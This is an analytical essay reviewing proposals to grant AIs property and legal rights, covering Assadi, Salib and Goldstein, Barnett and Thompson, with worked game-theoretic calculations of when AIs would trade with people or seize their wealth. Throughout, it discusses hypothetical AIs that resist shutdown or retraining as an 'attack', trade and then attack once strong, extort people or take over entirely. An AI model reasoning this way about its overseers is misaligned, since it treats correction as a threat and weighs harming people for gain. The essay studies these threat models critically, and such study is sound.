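Guive Assadi develops the argument further in *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last edited in January 2026. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He describes secure property as a focal point, an arrangement that each party keeps to because it expects the others to do the same. Owners do not need to like one another, be equally strong, or have an instinct for ownership. People seem to lack that instinct, since hunter-gatherer bands typically make good hunters share their kills and have sometimes murdered those who refused.

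Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Other Americans do care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the main reason they leave Alaska alone is that taking everything would destroy trust in property. People elsewhere would wonder who was next. They would work and invest less, so even those who kept their property would find less to buy. Assadi cites the collapse of the Russian economy under the Bolsheviks as evidence of how much damage this can do.

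He applies the same reasoning to AIs. If a coalition of them took everything people owned, every AI would have reason to doubt that its own property was safe. The protection doesn't depend on people working, so it could extend even to the retired teacher. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) make a similar proposal for AI rights, but in theirs the gains come from trade, and Assadi reads them as assuming that AIs will want to buy human labour.

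The argument requires AIs to own something, because an AI without property loses nothing if the property system collapses. Assadi therefore wants the law to let AIs earn wages and hold assets. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a 2026 interview with Daniel Filan, he said he would give these rights to AIs whose goals are fairly consistent over time, which excludes models like Claude Opus 4.5. Misaligned AIs could qualify. For example, a paperclip maximiser could take a job, invest its pay and buy paperclips, and it would end up with fewer paperclips if it attempted a revolution and failed. Assadi would not expect property to restrain an AI that specifically wanted to hurt people.

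Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property whatever the laws are, because they will earn more than people and invest the money. The human share would then shrink much as in the example based on Hanson's growth rates.

### How much risk would make theft unprofitable

A small human share also makes people less attractive to rob. Suppose AIs own 99 per cent of all wealth and people own 1 per cent, so that the AIs' assets pay 99 dollars a year for every dollar that people receive. If AIs discount the future at 5 per cent a year, their income is worth 99/0.05 = 1,980 dollars today. Seizing the human share would raise it to 100 dollars a year. But suppose the seizure also added a yearly risk h that the AIs would lose everything. Their income would then be worth 100/(0.05 + h), and they would break even when

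h = 0.05 × 1/99 = 0.0005.

The break-even increase is about 0.05 percentage points, or one extra chance in 2,000 each year. Any larger increase would leave the AIs worse off. If people held 30 per cent of wealth, it would be 0.05 × 30/70, or about 2.1 percentage points.

The calculation treats all AIs as a single owner, but a smaller group might do the stealing and keep the proceeds:

| Who seizes the property | Their share of all wealth | Human share seized | Extra yearly risk that cancels the gain |
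|---|---|---|---|
| All AIs together | 99% | 1% | 0.05 points |
| All AIs together | 70% | 30% | 2.1 points |
| A group of AIs | 10% | 1% | 0.5 points |
| A smaller group of AIs | 1% | 1% | 5 points |

*Illustrative figures for a discount rate of 5 per cent a year.*

The smaller group doubles its wealth, so it would accept a hundred times as much risk as all AIs acting together. The other AIs face the added danger and gain nothing. Assadi suggests that they might therefore police the thieves, if they are strong and organised enough. An AI impatient enough to discount the future at 50 per cent a year would accept ten times as much risk as the table shows.

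All these figures rest on the assumption that seizing human property raises the risk to AI property. If AIs could rob people without making one another feel less secure, h would be zero and theft would be profitable, however little people owned.

Seizing people's property could even reduce the risk to AIs. Filan thinks early AIs would probably want to kill people mainly because people might stop them or build rival AIs. Suppose people posed a risk of 0.1 points a year to AI property, and disempowering them removed it. In the 99-to-1 example, mistrust among AIs would then have to add at least 0.15 points to make the seizure unprofitable. With so little wealth at stake, the AIs' choice would depend mostly on whether the seizure removed more risk than it added. Assadi answered that property rights would change the calculation, but he did not estimate by how much.

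### Which AIs would expect to be next

Filan mainly objects that working AIs could easily tell themselves apart from people who produce nothing. He and Assadi discuss an economy with three grades of AI, in which the A machines do the simplest jobs, the C machines do the hardest, and people do none. Robbing people would not reduce this economy's workforce. An A machine might conclude that owners are safe as long as they are useful, and carry on working.

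Assadi replied that the A machines will also become obsolete while still owning their savings. If the strong may rob anyone who has stopped being useful, these machines would be robbed next. This argument requires AI progress to continue after people drop out of the economy, and old AIs to remain separate owners instead of upgrading themselves. Filan found continued progress plausible but suspected that AIs would be much easier to upgrade than people.

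Obsolescence might also make AIs more dangerous. Carl Shulman argued in a 2008 post, summarised by MinibearRex (2012), that slightly better ems would keep outcompeting older models. Older ems facing eviction would resent it, and might be smart, fast and united enough to threaten people. They would have a reason to defend property only if they had savings, but in Hanson's own scenario most ems barely earn enough to exist.

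The most advanced AIs might never expect to become obsolete. Filan imagined that they made up 60 per cent of the workforce and weaker AIs the other 40 per cent. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might respond to an attack on people with something like a general strike, or at least demand higher pay. If their wages came to 40 per cent of output, a 2.5 per cent raise would cost their employers 1 per cent of output, as much as the employers could gain by seizing a human share of 1 per cent. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could also destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could wreck the computers first. He added that small models may be the best tool for repetitive work, in which case the winners would have to rebuild them.

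Filan also asked why the same reasoning doesn't protect pigs. People may soon live alongside far more capable beings, so they have some reason to set an example by treating weaker ones well. Filan's impression is that people who work on AI risk are more often vegetarian than the general population, but that most still eat meat. Assadi replied that pigs don't observe a rule against killing either, and that most people have never thought about how AIs might judge them, whereas every AI will know that stronger successors are coming. Pigs are a poor analogy for property owners, but the people who work on AI risk do know that stronger beings may be coming, and in Filan's example most of them still eat meat.

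### Rights within one group only

Slave societies present a more direct challenge. For generations, American courts protected slave owners' land and money from other owners while treating enslaved people as property. Owners had little reason to fear that they would be enslaved next, because the law drew the line by race. AIs could draw an equally clear line around humans. In his post *Retiring Humans*, Hanson complained that people overlook the economic reasons for leaving retirees' savings alone. A reader objected that robots would have "a pretty clear characteristic to coordinate around".

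The disagreement is about what AIs would infer from an attack on people. If they inferred that weak owners lose their property, many would feel threatened, and the added risk in the calculation could easily exceed 0.05 points. If they inferred only that humans lose their property, the added risk could be close to zero. A slave society doesn't meet Hanson's condition that the strong use the same law with everyone, but that doesn't explain why AIs would choose to meet it.

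Assadi replies that conflicts could form along many lines besides the one between humans and AIs. If many kinds of AI develop gradually and join organisations alongside people, rival coalitions will probably have both on each side. Most divisions between groups never lead to war, and wars rarely end in extermination. Assadi thinks that denying AIs rights would give them all a shared grievance, making the line between them and people more prominent. In a 2010 passage reprinted on Overcoming Bias, Hanson similarly recommended making the distinction between "them" and "us" less salient than other distinctions.

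Coalitions of humans and AIs would protect people best while people still did useful work, since a firm that robbed its human engineers would lose them to a competitor. Once people owned property but no longer worked, a coalition could drop its human members without losing any labour. Shared investments might still help. If a fund held the savings of a teacher and ten thousand retired AIs, seizing the whole fund would alarm every AI with savings. But if the share register recorded which holders were human, whoever controlled the register could cancel only the humans' shares.

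AIs could also impoverish people without breaking any property rule. One reader of Hanson's reply to Chalmers on Overcoming Bias suggested that hyperinflation could wipe out inherited wealth. The same reader imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal, and asked on what basis ten billion humans could object. Such a law would apply to everyone equally but would harm only humans, because they need oxygen to breathe.

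### Where Assadi's argument stops working

Assadi accepts that AIs would abandon the present system of property if they had something better to switch to, and he discusses three alternatives.

Assadi's argument offers no protection against a single superintelligent AI that owns everything. If that AI could meet all its own needs, it would have no markets to protect and no other owners to alarm. Assadi considers the sudden takeoff that would produce such an AI unlikely.

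Another possibility is that only those with superhuman powers of coordination would have property rights. If AIs could act together as one agent, they would not need property rights to settle their disputes. Assadi doubts they could, because even perfectly rational parties keep secrets from one another and have trouble binding themselves to promises. He also thinks unequal skill is not enough to cause expropriation. Amazon uses contracts and software that a man selling ice cream on the beach would struggle to understand, yet it leaves his property alone. But a state stronger than Amazon also protects the ice cream seller. People would lack that protection if those best at coordinating were also the strongest force in society.

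The last is property for AIs only, and here Assadi relies on his reply about mixed coalitions.

In the interview with Filan, Assadi put the risk of an outcome like human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 per cent if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not. He thinks much of the remaining risk comes from one AI, or one tightly coordinated society of AIs, rapidly overtaking the rest of the economy.

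### Wages as a reason to align AI

Assadi also argues that property rights would change what companies build. If an AI could refuse work and keep its pay, its developer could recover the cost of training only by making an AI that chose to hand over the money. Suppose training costs a billion dollars and the AI earns 300 million a year after running costs. An AI that gives its developer 80 per cent of that repays the investment in just over four years. One that gives 5 per cent takes 67 years, so no company would want to build it. Developers would therefore have to put more effort into alignment.

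Filan asked why companies would need this incentive if a revolt by AIs without rights would be so dangerous. Assadi answered that a revolt would endanger everyone, so each company would ignore most of the danger, whereas wages would go to the company that had aligned its AI. This is hard to reconcile with Hanson's claim that makers and customers bear most of the harm from alignment mistakes. Assadi's account seems more plausible for a disaster that would harm the public as a whole.

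Filan also objected that a company has little reason to build an AI unless it can train the AI to give away its wages, and a company that can do that can probably train it to do whatever else the company wants, in which case property rights add little safety. Assadi accepted much of this and described his proposal as a "conditional pause", which would take effect only if alignment turned out to be hard. He expects the first AIs to be easy to align but thinks values will drift over later generations, and that people will then need property rights for protection. As a compromise, he suggested the law could give developers a fixed share of an AI's income.

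An AI's willingness to pay its developer is a narrow test of alignment. The AI might hand over its wages so that its developer makes more copies of it, or pay its developer faithfully while defrauding everyone else. The developer in the example also needs its AI to cooperate for only about four years to recover the investment, while the retired teacher needs AIs to respect her property for the rest of her life.

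## The case that trade would pay both sides better than conflict

Assadi's argument works even if people have nothing to sell, whereas Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from what people and AIs could sell each other. They argue that the two sides are heading for a conflict that would leave both worse off, and that ordinary trade could give each a reason to avoid it. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue, as companies already can.

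### A game in which both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein model humans and AIs as two players in a game, each acting as a single decision-maker. The AIs can plan ahead and have goals that partly conflict with people's. They are too strong for people to be sure of controlling them, but not strong enough to fight a war without risk. Each player can attack the other or ignore it. An attack is any attempt to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, including shutting an AI down or retraining it.

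| | People ignore AIs | People attack AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs ignore people | 3,000 each | AIs 0, people 5,000 |
| AIs attack people | AIs 5,000, people 0 | 1,000 each |

*Payoffs from Salib and Goldstein, who say that only their relative sizes matter.*

If people leave the AIs alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by doing nothing. If people attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. Attacking is therefore better for the AIs whatever people do, and better for people whatever the AIs do. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

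Property law helps create the dilemma. Suppose a company owns an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 40 per cent, and could replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The company gains by shutting the first AI down, and the police would help if the AI resisted. If the AI only escaped or killed one executive, it would still face everyone who sided with the company, so it has reason to disable all of them at once. The public shares the risk of this retaliation, though the company keeps the benefit of the better AI.

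Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could describe the situation, including some in which peace is easier to reach. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

### Why threats and simple protections are not enough

In Thompson's game, fear of punishment can stop an AI from stealing zinc because the AI could buy the zinc instead. An AI that is property cannot buy anything and already expects its owner to shut it down, so the threat of a further penalty does not deter it.

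A law against deleting AIs or rewriting their goals would do slightly better, though owners could still make the AIs work for them all day. Salib and Goldstein suppose that such a law shifts 1,500 from people to AIs, so that people get 3,500 from exploiting obedient AIs and the AIs get 1,500. With these numbers, the law produces peace, because the AIs prefer 1,500 to the 1,000 they would get from war, and people prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get from leaving the AIs alone.

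But small changes in the numbers undo it. The AIs will fight unless they gain more than 1,000. People will stop exploiting the AIs unless they keep more than 3,000, and if they stop, the AIs would do best by attacking. No level of protection can meet both conditions unless a lone attacker's payoff is above 4,000. The AIs would also doubt that the law would last, since everything it gives them comes at people's expense. If people expected AIs to become stronger, they might prefer to break the promise while they could still win.

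### Many small trades

People and AIs could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore turn to ordinary contracts. For example, a company could sell an AI computing time in return for a vaccine design. If either side cheated, a court could order it to pay damages.

In their example, an honest sale is worth 3 to each side. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5, so sellers expect to be cheated and no sale takes place. A court reduces the buyer's gain from cheating to 2, so both sides keep the bargain. The AI also needs property rights, so that it can keep its earnings, and the right to sue anyone who damages it or threatens to.

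In the article's model, people and AIs can trade repeatedly but attack only once. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it would get by attacking alone, so peace is then the best outcome for both.

This calculation counts distant gains as fully as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades were needed. In fact, if the players discount heavily enough, no number of trades will do. With a discount factor δ from one trade to the next, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. How patient the players must be depends on how often they trade:

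| Time between trades | Highest yearly discount at which peace pays |
|---|---|
| One day | 20% |
| One week | 3% |
| One month | 0.7% |
| One year | 0.06% |

*Calculated from Salib and Goldstein's payoffs of 3 for a trade and 5,000 for a successful attack.*

If the two sides trade daily, an attack is worth about four and a half years of commerce. Any yearly chance that trade will end for another reason acts like discounting, so it counts towards these limits.

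The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it had earned before. This matters because an AI that kept its earnings could gain more by trading first and attacking later than by trading throughout. In the article's appendix, a successful attack is worth 10 and each of three rounds of trade is worth 4, so three honest rounds bring 12. An AI that traded honestly for two rounds, kept the 8 it had earned and then attacked successfully would finish with 18. A long war might destroy those savings, though they might survive a quick victory.

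If attackers can keep their savings, only the prospect of future trade deters them, and that deterrent fails if either side can foresee a last trade. In Filan's interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib agreed that if everyone could predict when war would come, they would do better to start it now. The prize for attacking would probably also grow, because trade makes both sides richer and a richer victim has more to steal. The model keeps the prize fixed at 5,000.

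### Conflict remains a second equilibrium

Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, mutual attack is an equilibrium, meaning neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. An AI that expects people to attack gets nothing by continuing to trade and 1,000 by attacking. For peace to hold, each side therefore has to be confident that the other won't attack.

Under the article's payoffs, if lasting trade is worth V to each side, trading is the better choice when the probability that the other side will also trade is above 1,000/(V − 4,000). Peace becomes possible at 1,667 trades, where V is 5,001, but it is extremely fragile because each side has to be 99.9 per cent sure that the other will trade. The required confidence falls to 50 per cent at 2,000 trades and to 17 per cent at about 3,300.

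Salib and Goldstein think legal rights for AIs would help create this confidence. Judges and police mostly follow the law as written, so changing the law would change what AIs could expect from them. They recommend granting rights early, while people could still easily exploit the AIs. Giving up the profit from exploitation would be a costly signal, and therefore more convincing than a promise. This could prevent a war caused by mutual suspicion, but it would not help if trade with people stopped being worth much.

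### What people could sell

At first, people might be better than AIs at some jobs. Salib and Goldstein suggest that training data may be hard to get in some fields, that robots may be clumsy at delicate work, and that AIs trained on human writing might prefer to have people do certain things. They expect these advantages to run out eventually. After that, trade in labour would depend on comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other output to do it than the other party would.

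Suppose an AI has 100 hours of computing a day. In each hour it can produce ten research results or make five spare parts for its servers. A person can make one part an hour and would need ten hours to produce a research result. The AI is faster at both. It needs 50 parts a day, and making them itself would take ten hours of computing, leaving enough for 900 research results. If it instead trades people one result for each part, it can produce 1,000 results, give them 50 and keep 950. People get 50 results for 50 hours of work, instead of the 500 hours they would need to produce those results themselves.

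The AI gives up two research results for each part it makes, while a person gives up only a tenth of a result. Both gain if the AI trades people any amount in between for each part. If the AI became twice as good at research but no better at making parts, it would give up four results per part, so it could offer people more and still gain. This is why Salib and Goldstein think trade could survive even a very large gap in ability. In their own example, an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers pays people to maintain its servers so that it can spend its computing on primes.

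### The copying objection

This example limits the AI to 100 hours of computing, but an AI can copy itself onto any suitable computer. Suppose instead that it can rent as much computing as it likes for 50 cents an hour. It makes five parts per hour of computing, so replacing an hour of human work costs 10 cents. No buyer will then pay a person more than 10 cents an hour. At that wage, earning the 20 dollars a day that someone might need to live would take 200 hours of work.

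People still have a comparative advantage in making parts, and might well find work at 9 cents an hour. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that comparative advantage determines who should do which task to maximise output, not what anyone earns. Restrepo derives the same ceiling on wages for an economy with plentiful computing.

A commenter on *will we ever run out of new jobs* argues that comparative advantage matters only when the pool of workers adapts slowly, whereas AIs can copy themselves until they run out of hardware. This objection fits Kulveit's broader criticism in *post agi economics as if nothing ever happens* that economists apply familiar assumptions to a very different economy. In textbook examples of trade, the number of workers on each side is fixed, but AIs can add workers whenever that is cheaper than hiring humans.

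Salib and Goldstein point out that although AIs can copy themselves, every copy needs chips and electricity. If chips were so scarce that an hour of computing cost 200 dollars, replacing an hour of human work in the example would cost 40 dollars. People can live without advanced chips, so an AI short of them could pay people in food or energy and save its computing for research.

If energy were the scarce resource, the argument would favour conflict, because people need energy too. Salib and Goldstein say that an AI limited by energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". The economist Noah Smith, on whose work they draw, similarly argues in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people keep good jobs only if something limits AI without limiting people. He therefore favours legal restrictions on the land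 and energy that data centres can use.

So copying AIs does not by itself make human work worthless, but cheap computing would. Competition between chipmakers should push the price of computing towards the cost of making more chips, however valuable an AI's research is. Wages could stay high only if something kept people and AIs from making enough chips, and both would have a strong incentive to remove that obstacle.

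Low wages would also weaken the incentive for peace. Suppose a person owns property worth 100,000 dollars and works 2,000 hours a year. If computing can replace each hour of work for 10 cents, the AI saves at most 200 dollars a year by employing this person, even at no wage. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, that saving is worth 4,000 dollars today, far less than the property. A participant in the discussion of *comparative advantage and ai* noted that the theorem shows trading is at least as good as leaving each other alone, but not that it is better than killing the other party and taking their things.

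People could sell land and other resources as well as labour, but Salib and Goldstein note that this would protect them only until the AIs had bought what they wanted. Filan objected that explaining a job to a person might take an AI more effort than doing it. Salib accepted this, and agreed that wages could fall too low to live on. He said the important thing is that it should not be obvious that trade will end. Filan wondered whether people should avoid studying the question, or at least not tell the AIs the answer.

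### Peace without valuable labour

War also destroys resources. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, each side has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each side more than that, and such a division exists even if they never trade.

As AIs become stronger, however, people would get less from a peaceful settlement. If the AIs had a 95 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy only 2 per cent of resources, they could expect to end up with about 93 per cent of the resources by fighting. A settlement would still be possible, but it would leave people with no more than about 7 per cent. There would also be a commitment problem, because people would have to trust the AIs not to demand more as they grew stronger still.

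Salib and Goldstein suggest ways to ensure that AIs would have much to lose from war. An imperfect off-switch would help, since even a moderate chance of being shut down makes war worse for them. People could also build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs took over. That would hurt the AIs more than it would hurt people, who can do most of their ordinary computing on other hardware.

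### AIs that grow rich and then attack

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI that could defeat people with almost no loss to itself and had no use for them. Their proposal is for moderately powerful AIs, and they recognise that trade could help such an AI gain power. It might trade peacefully for years, spend its earnings on better hardware or weapons, and attack once it was sure of winning.

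They reply that without rights the conflict would happen anyway, so at worst rights only delay it. They concede that the delay could make people more likely to lose. They conclude that rights would reduce the danger overall, but this depends on conflict being nearly certain without rights, as it is in the game they chose. If the chance of conflict without rights were instead 30 per cent, and people would win half the time, their risk of defeat would be 15 per cent. If rights reduced the chance of conflict to 20 per cent, but the AIs were by then rich enough to win nine times out of ten, the risk would rise to 18 per cent.

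To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs would be barred from improving their own abilities without human oversight, and from investing in weapons or political influence. They would have to record how they used their computing power. They would have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves. Penalties would depend on how much power an AI stood to gain from an offence, since the offence might not have harmed anyone yet. An AI with property and a future income has something to lose, so fines could work where threats against an owned AI would not. But people would still need to discover violations and be strong enough to collect the fines.

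### People who confiscate AI wealth

People might break the peace instead. The proposal doesn't require giving AIs the vote, so a human legislature could tax away everything they earned. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and non-citizens also lack political rights, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become meaningless, because doing so would drive away too much business.

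Even ordinary taxes would make peace less attractive to AIs. If AIs paid half their gains in tax, they would need 3,334 trades to earn more than they could by attacking, and at a rate of 90 per cent, 16,667. But people may need to tax AIs heavily to live. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a companion post to the safety article, recommends taxing and redistributing large fortunes if free AIs come to own much of the economy. It argues that AIs would work harder and innovate more if they could keep their earnings, and that even if they consumed half of all resources, faster growth would eventually leave people better off. If the economy grew by 10 per cent a year with free AIs and 8 per cent without them, people's half would take about 38 years to match what they would have had without free AIs.

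The richer AIs became, the more tempted people would be to confiscate their wealth. If AIs owned 99 per cent of everything, people could make themselves a hundred times richer by passing a single law. AIs that expected such a law would have good reason to take control of the legislature first, and they might do so without breaking a contract or stealing anything.

Rights would also reduce what companies could earn from building AIs. Filan suggested that the proposal might therefore act as a pause on AI development. Salib replied that AIs could owe their makers perhaps 15 or 20 per cent of their revenue until investors had earned a large but limited return.

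### Barnett's case for AI freedom

Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* builds on Salib and Goldstein's proposal. (Filan says Barnett works at Mechanize, Assadi's employer.) Barnett expects the first misaligned AIs with long-term goals to be too weak to take over the world, and to try to escape or ask for more freedom instead. If people respond only with tighter control, the AIs have a reason to hide what they want and become better at deception. An AI that could legally own property and pursue its goals would have less reason to hide them.

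Barnett wants people to keep some controls while granting these freedoms. He thinks people would lose little from the policy if alignment turned out to be easy, because aligned AIs could give their income to people. He also argues on moral grounds that it is arbitrary to count only human preferences if AIs have equally sophisticated minds.

One commenter compared this to preventing burglary by handing burglars the money, arguing that an AI would look for ways to profit by breaking the law, whatever the law allowed. A paperclip maximiser can make more paperclips if it may own property, but it might make still more if it also secretly started a pandemic. In the commenter's example, the pandemic would double the AI's wealth, with a 40 per cent chance that someone would find out. Even if the AI lost everything when caught, it could expect on average to end up with 1.2 times its original wealth.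 Barnett answered that early AIs would fear retaliation from the survivors. Later AIs would be safer from retaliation but would also have less reason to attack people, who would no longer be much of an obstacle. That reply covers attacks meant to remove a rival, but an AI might still attack people to take their land or savings.

Barnett also cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational opponents can usually find a settlement that both prefer to war. The commenter replied that the settlement might be extortion. An AI could demand money for not releasing a pandemic, then demand more five minutes later. As people became weaker, the AI might offer them less and less, until it offered only a painless death. Barnett thought that people would still be better off than if AIs had never existed, and could probably secure a comfortable retirement, but he acknowledged that he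 had not fully defended this view.

They disagreed most about why people obey rules. The commenter believes that nearly everyone has an innate desire to fit in, so the honest majority will punish cheats even when they lose something by it. In the commenter's view, police and judges among AIs without this desire would be as ready to cheat as anyone else. Barnett thinks that people developed property and contract law because these solved practical problems, and that AIs facing the same problems would adopt similar rules. Another participant pointed out that companies and states pursue their own interests ruthlessly, yet institutions often make them useful to others. The commenter answered that companies also lobby to weaken the rules they must follow, and that the people who run them, unlike AIs, need breathable air.

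## The case that an unchecked superintelligence would still hold back

Salib and Goldstein accept that legal rights would not restrain an AI that could defeat people with almost no loss to itself. In Growiec and Prettner's model, such an AI leaves people with nothing. Thompson thinks this conclusion is hasty, because an AI that cares nothing about people might still get more of what it wants by letting them keep working than by robbing or killing them. Thompson describes four situations, each removing another of people's defences, and works out when the AI would stop short of taking everything.

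### Punishment and escape

The mildest situation is the zinc game described earlier, in which courts still work and the paperclip-making AI trades only if people would find it worthwhile to punish a theft. If the stolen zinc is worth $1,000 and recovering it would cost $5,000, people are better off doing nothing, so the AI can expect to go unpunished. Thompson compares such losses to the crime that societies tolerate because stopping all of it would cost too much. But an AI could repeat a small theft thousands of times, so people might need to punish some thefts at a loss to deter the rest.

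Next, Thompson supposes that no government can punish the AI, but several equally strong superintelligences each control a territory. People can move to a rival's territory and take part of their zinc production with them. If the local AI takes everything, they leave for good. It may therefore prefer to "skim", taking little enough that they stay. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft".

Moving helps people only if the rival takes less. Thompson suggests that it might, for example because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. If the rivals were all equally greedy, or agreed not to compete, nobody would gain by moving. An AI whose miners left would also still have the ore, and could use machines to mine it.

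### Olson's settled bandit

In the third situation, one superintelligence rules and people have nowhere to go. Thompson borrows an argument from the economist Mancur Olson. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), Olson wondered why Chinese villagers in the 1920s preferred a warlord who taxed them heavily all the time to bandits who robbed them and left. He answered that a bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out has a stake in what his victims produce. Such a bandit takes only part of it, because people who expect to lose everything stop producing.

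Suppose a village would grow 100 sacks of grain without taxes, and grows one sack fewer for every percentage point of tax. A tax of 50 per cent raises 25 sacks, the most any rate can raise. The villagers keep the other 25, a quarter of what they would have had without the tax. Olson expects a selfish ruler to choose the rate that raises the most revenue, and to pay for roads or policing whenever they bring in more tax than they cost. He compares such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

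Thompson applies this to an AI that can either tax people every year or take everything at once. Let T be its yearly gain from taxing. If it takes everything, it gains S in the first year and only s in each later year, because people have lost their equipment and their reason to work. Its discount factor δ says how much it values next year's gain relative to the same gain now. A yearly gain of T that lasts forever is worth T + δT + δ²T + …, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). The AI therefore taxes if

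T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives Thompson's central condition:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The left side is the discounted loss of output that a seizure would cause, and the right side is what the AI gives up this year by taxing instead of seizing. The condition also applies when there are rivals, in which case s is what the AI can still collect after people have moved away.

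If S = 100, T = 20 and s = 5, seizing brings in 80 more than taxing in the first year and 15 less in every later year. The AI prefers to tax if its discount factor δ is at least 80/95, or about 0.84. An investor who wants a return of about 19 per cent a year has the same discount factor, so the AI would not need to be unusually patient.

Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, which describes Stalin and Mao poorly. The objection may apply less to an AI that only wants to make paperclips, since it would have no interest in ideology or glory and would kill the people it taxes only if that led to more paperclips.

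### When people are worth less than their land

Thompson's s is what the AI can still get from people after ruining them. But an AI that removed people could also use their land and energy itself. Suppose its own mines and solar farms on that land would yield 25 a year. Then s would be 25, more than T, and the condition would require a discount factor of at least 80/75, or about 1.07. No discount factor below 1 is enough, because the AI gains 80 immediately and another 5 in every later year, so being more patient would make the seizure more attractive to it.

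| Yearly gain after a seizure (s) | Lowest discount factor at which taxing pays | Equivalent yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.84 | 19% |
| 15 | 0.94 | 6% |
| 19 | 0.99 | 1.3% |
| 25 | None | None |

*Calculated from Thompson's condition with S = 100 and T = 20.*

Thompson's result therefore depends on people producing more for the AI than it could get from their resources without them. Thompson assumes that they do, and defends this in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage. The AI might have better uses for its computing than making zinc, such as interstellar engineering. As with wages, this argument weakens if computing becomes cheap. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* illustrates the problem with the example of trying to sell the billionaire Bernard Arnault a cookie for 77 dollars. Even if he valued the cookie at more than that, he would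 refuse if he could buy one elsewhere for less. Similarly, an AI that can build mining robots can get zinc without people.

People also use up much of what they produce. According to Olson, hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because captives could not produce enough beyond their own needs to make guarding them worthwhile. An AI might face the same problem. If it had to spend 16 of its 20 in taxes on guarding against sabotage, it would keep 4, less than the 5 it could get each year after ruining everyone.

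Thompson keeps the payoffs fixed, but they could also change over time. Suppose the land would yield 5 without the people on it, and better technology raised that by 10 per cent a year while taxes stayed at 20. After about fifteen years, the land would be worth more than the taxes. A patient AI that had taxed people until then would have good reason to take the land instead.

Some people would be at risk much sooner. The retired teacher produces nothing the AI could tax, so it could take her shares without losing output. It would have a reason to spare her only if seeing the seizure would make younger people work or save less.

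### Payment in advance

In Thompson's bleakest scenario, the AI deals with people only once and has no stake in what they produce later. If people made a large stock of zinc, the AI would take it, so they make only enough for themselves. If the AI wants more, it has to pay first and wait for delivery.

The idea comes from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), which studies African villages that supplied ivory, rubber and wax to caravans strong enough to rob them. The caravans paid in advance, and the villagers gathered the goods afterwards. Suppose an AI could pay people for zinc in the same way. The zinc is worth E = 10 to the AI after the payment, ignoring people and doing something else is worth I = 8, and robbing people who own almost nothing is worth 2. If β is the AI's discount factor for the wait, it pays when βE ≥ I, so β must be at least 0.8. A less patient AI leaves people alone,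 because ignoring them is still worth more than robbing them.

Land and energy cause the same trouble here as in the taxation case. People can stop making zinc, but an AI could still seize the land they live on. Leeson considers a similar problem, in which villages couldn't reduce their wealth to almost nothing because they held much of it as livestock and slaves. If seizing such wealth is worth W, and W is more than the raider could earn by staying away, the raider trades only if its discount factor is above W/E. In the zinc example, land worth 9 would raise the required discount factor from 0.8 to 0.9. If the land were worth 12, the AI would take it however patient it was, because even zinc delivered immediately would be worth only 10.

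The deal also has to hold after the AI has paid. Leeson notes that villagers usually wanted goods they would soon use up, such as alcohol, cloth and tobacco, so the caravans could not take back their payment later. People dealing with an AI would likewise be safer accepting food than machinery. But once paid, they would be tempted to keep the payment and do no work. Thompson's payoffs do not list the cost of that work separately. If the payment were worth 10, the work cost 4 and the AI could seize only 2 as punishment, people would get 6 by keeping their promise and 8 by breaking it. Owning more that the AI could seize would make their promise believable, but it would also make them more attractive to rob.

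Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. People might offer to pay it to stop, and Thompson argues that greater harm would give them more reason to find a way to pay. But greater harm would not necessarily give them more to offer, and an AI that needs nothing people have might not accept any payment they could make.

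### Would a superintelligence be patient?

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient because backups would free it from a natural lifespan, so most of its existence would lie in the future. But an agent may also discount the future because it expects to lose power. Olson points out that a ruler who cares only about the coming year gains by confiscating any asset worth more than a year's tax on it. Suppose an AI with backups values all years equally but has a 20 per cent chance each year of losing its position to a newer AI. Its discount factor is then 0.8, which is too low for taxation to be worthwhile in the first example.

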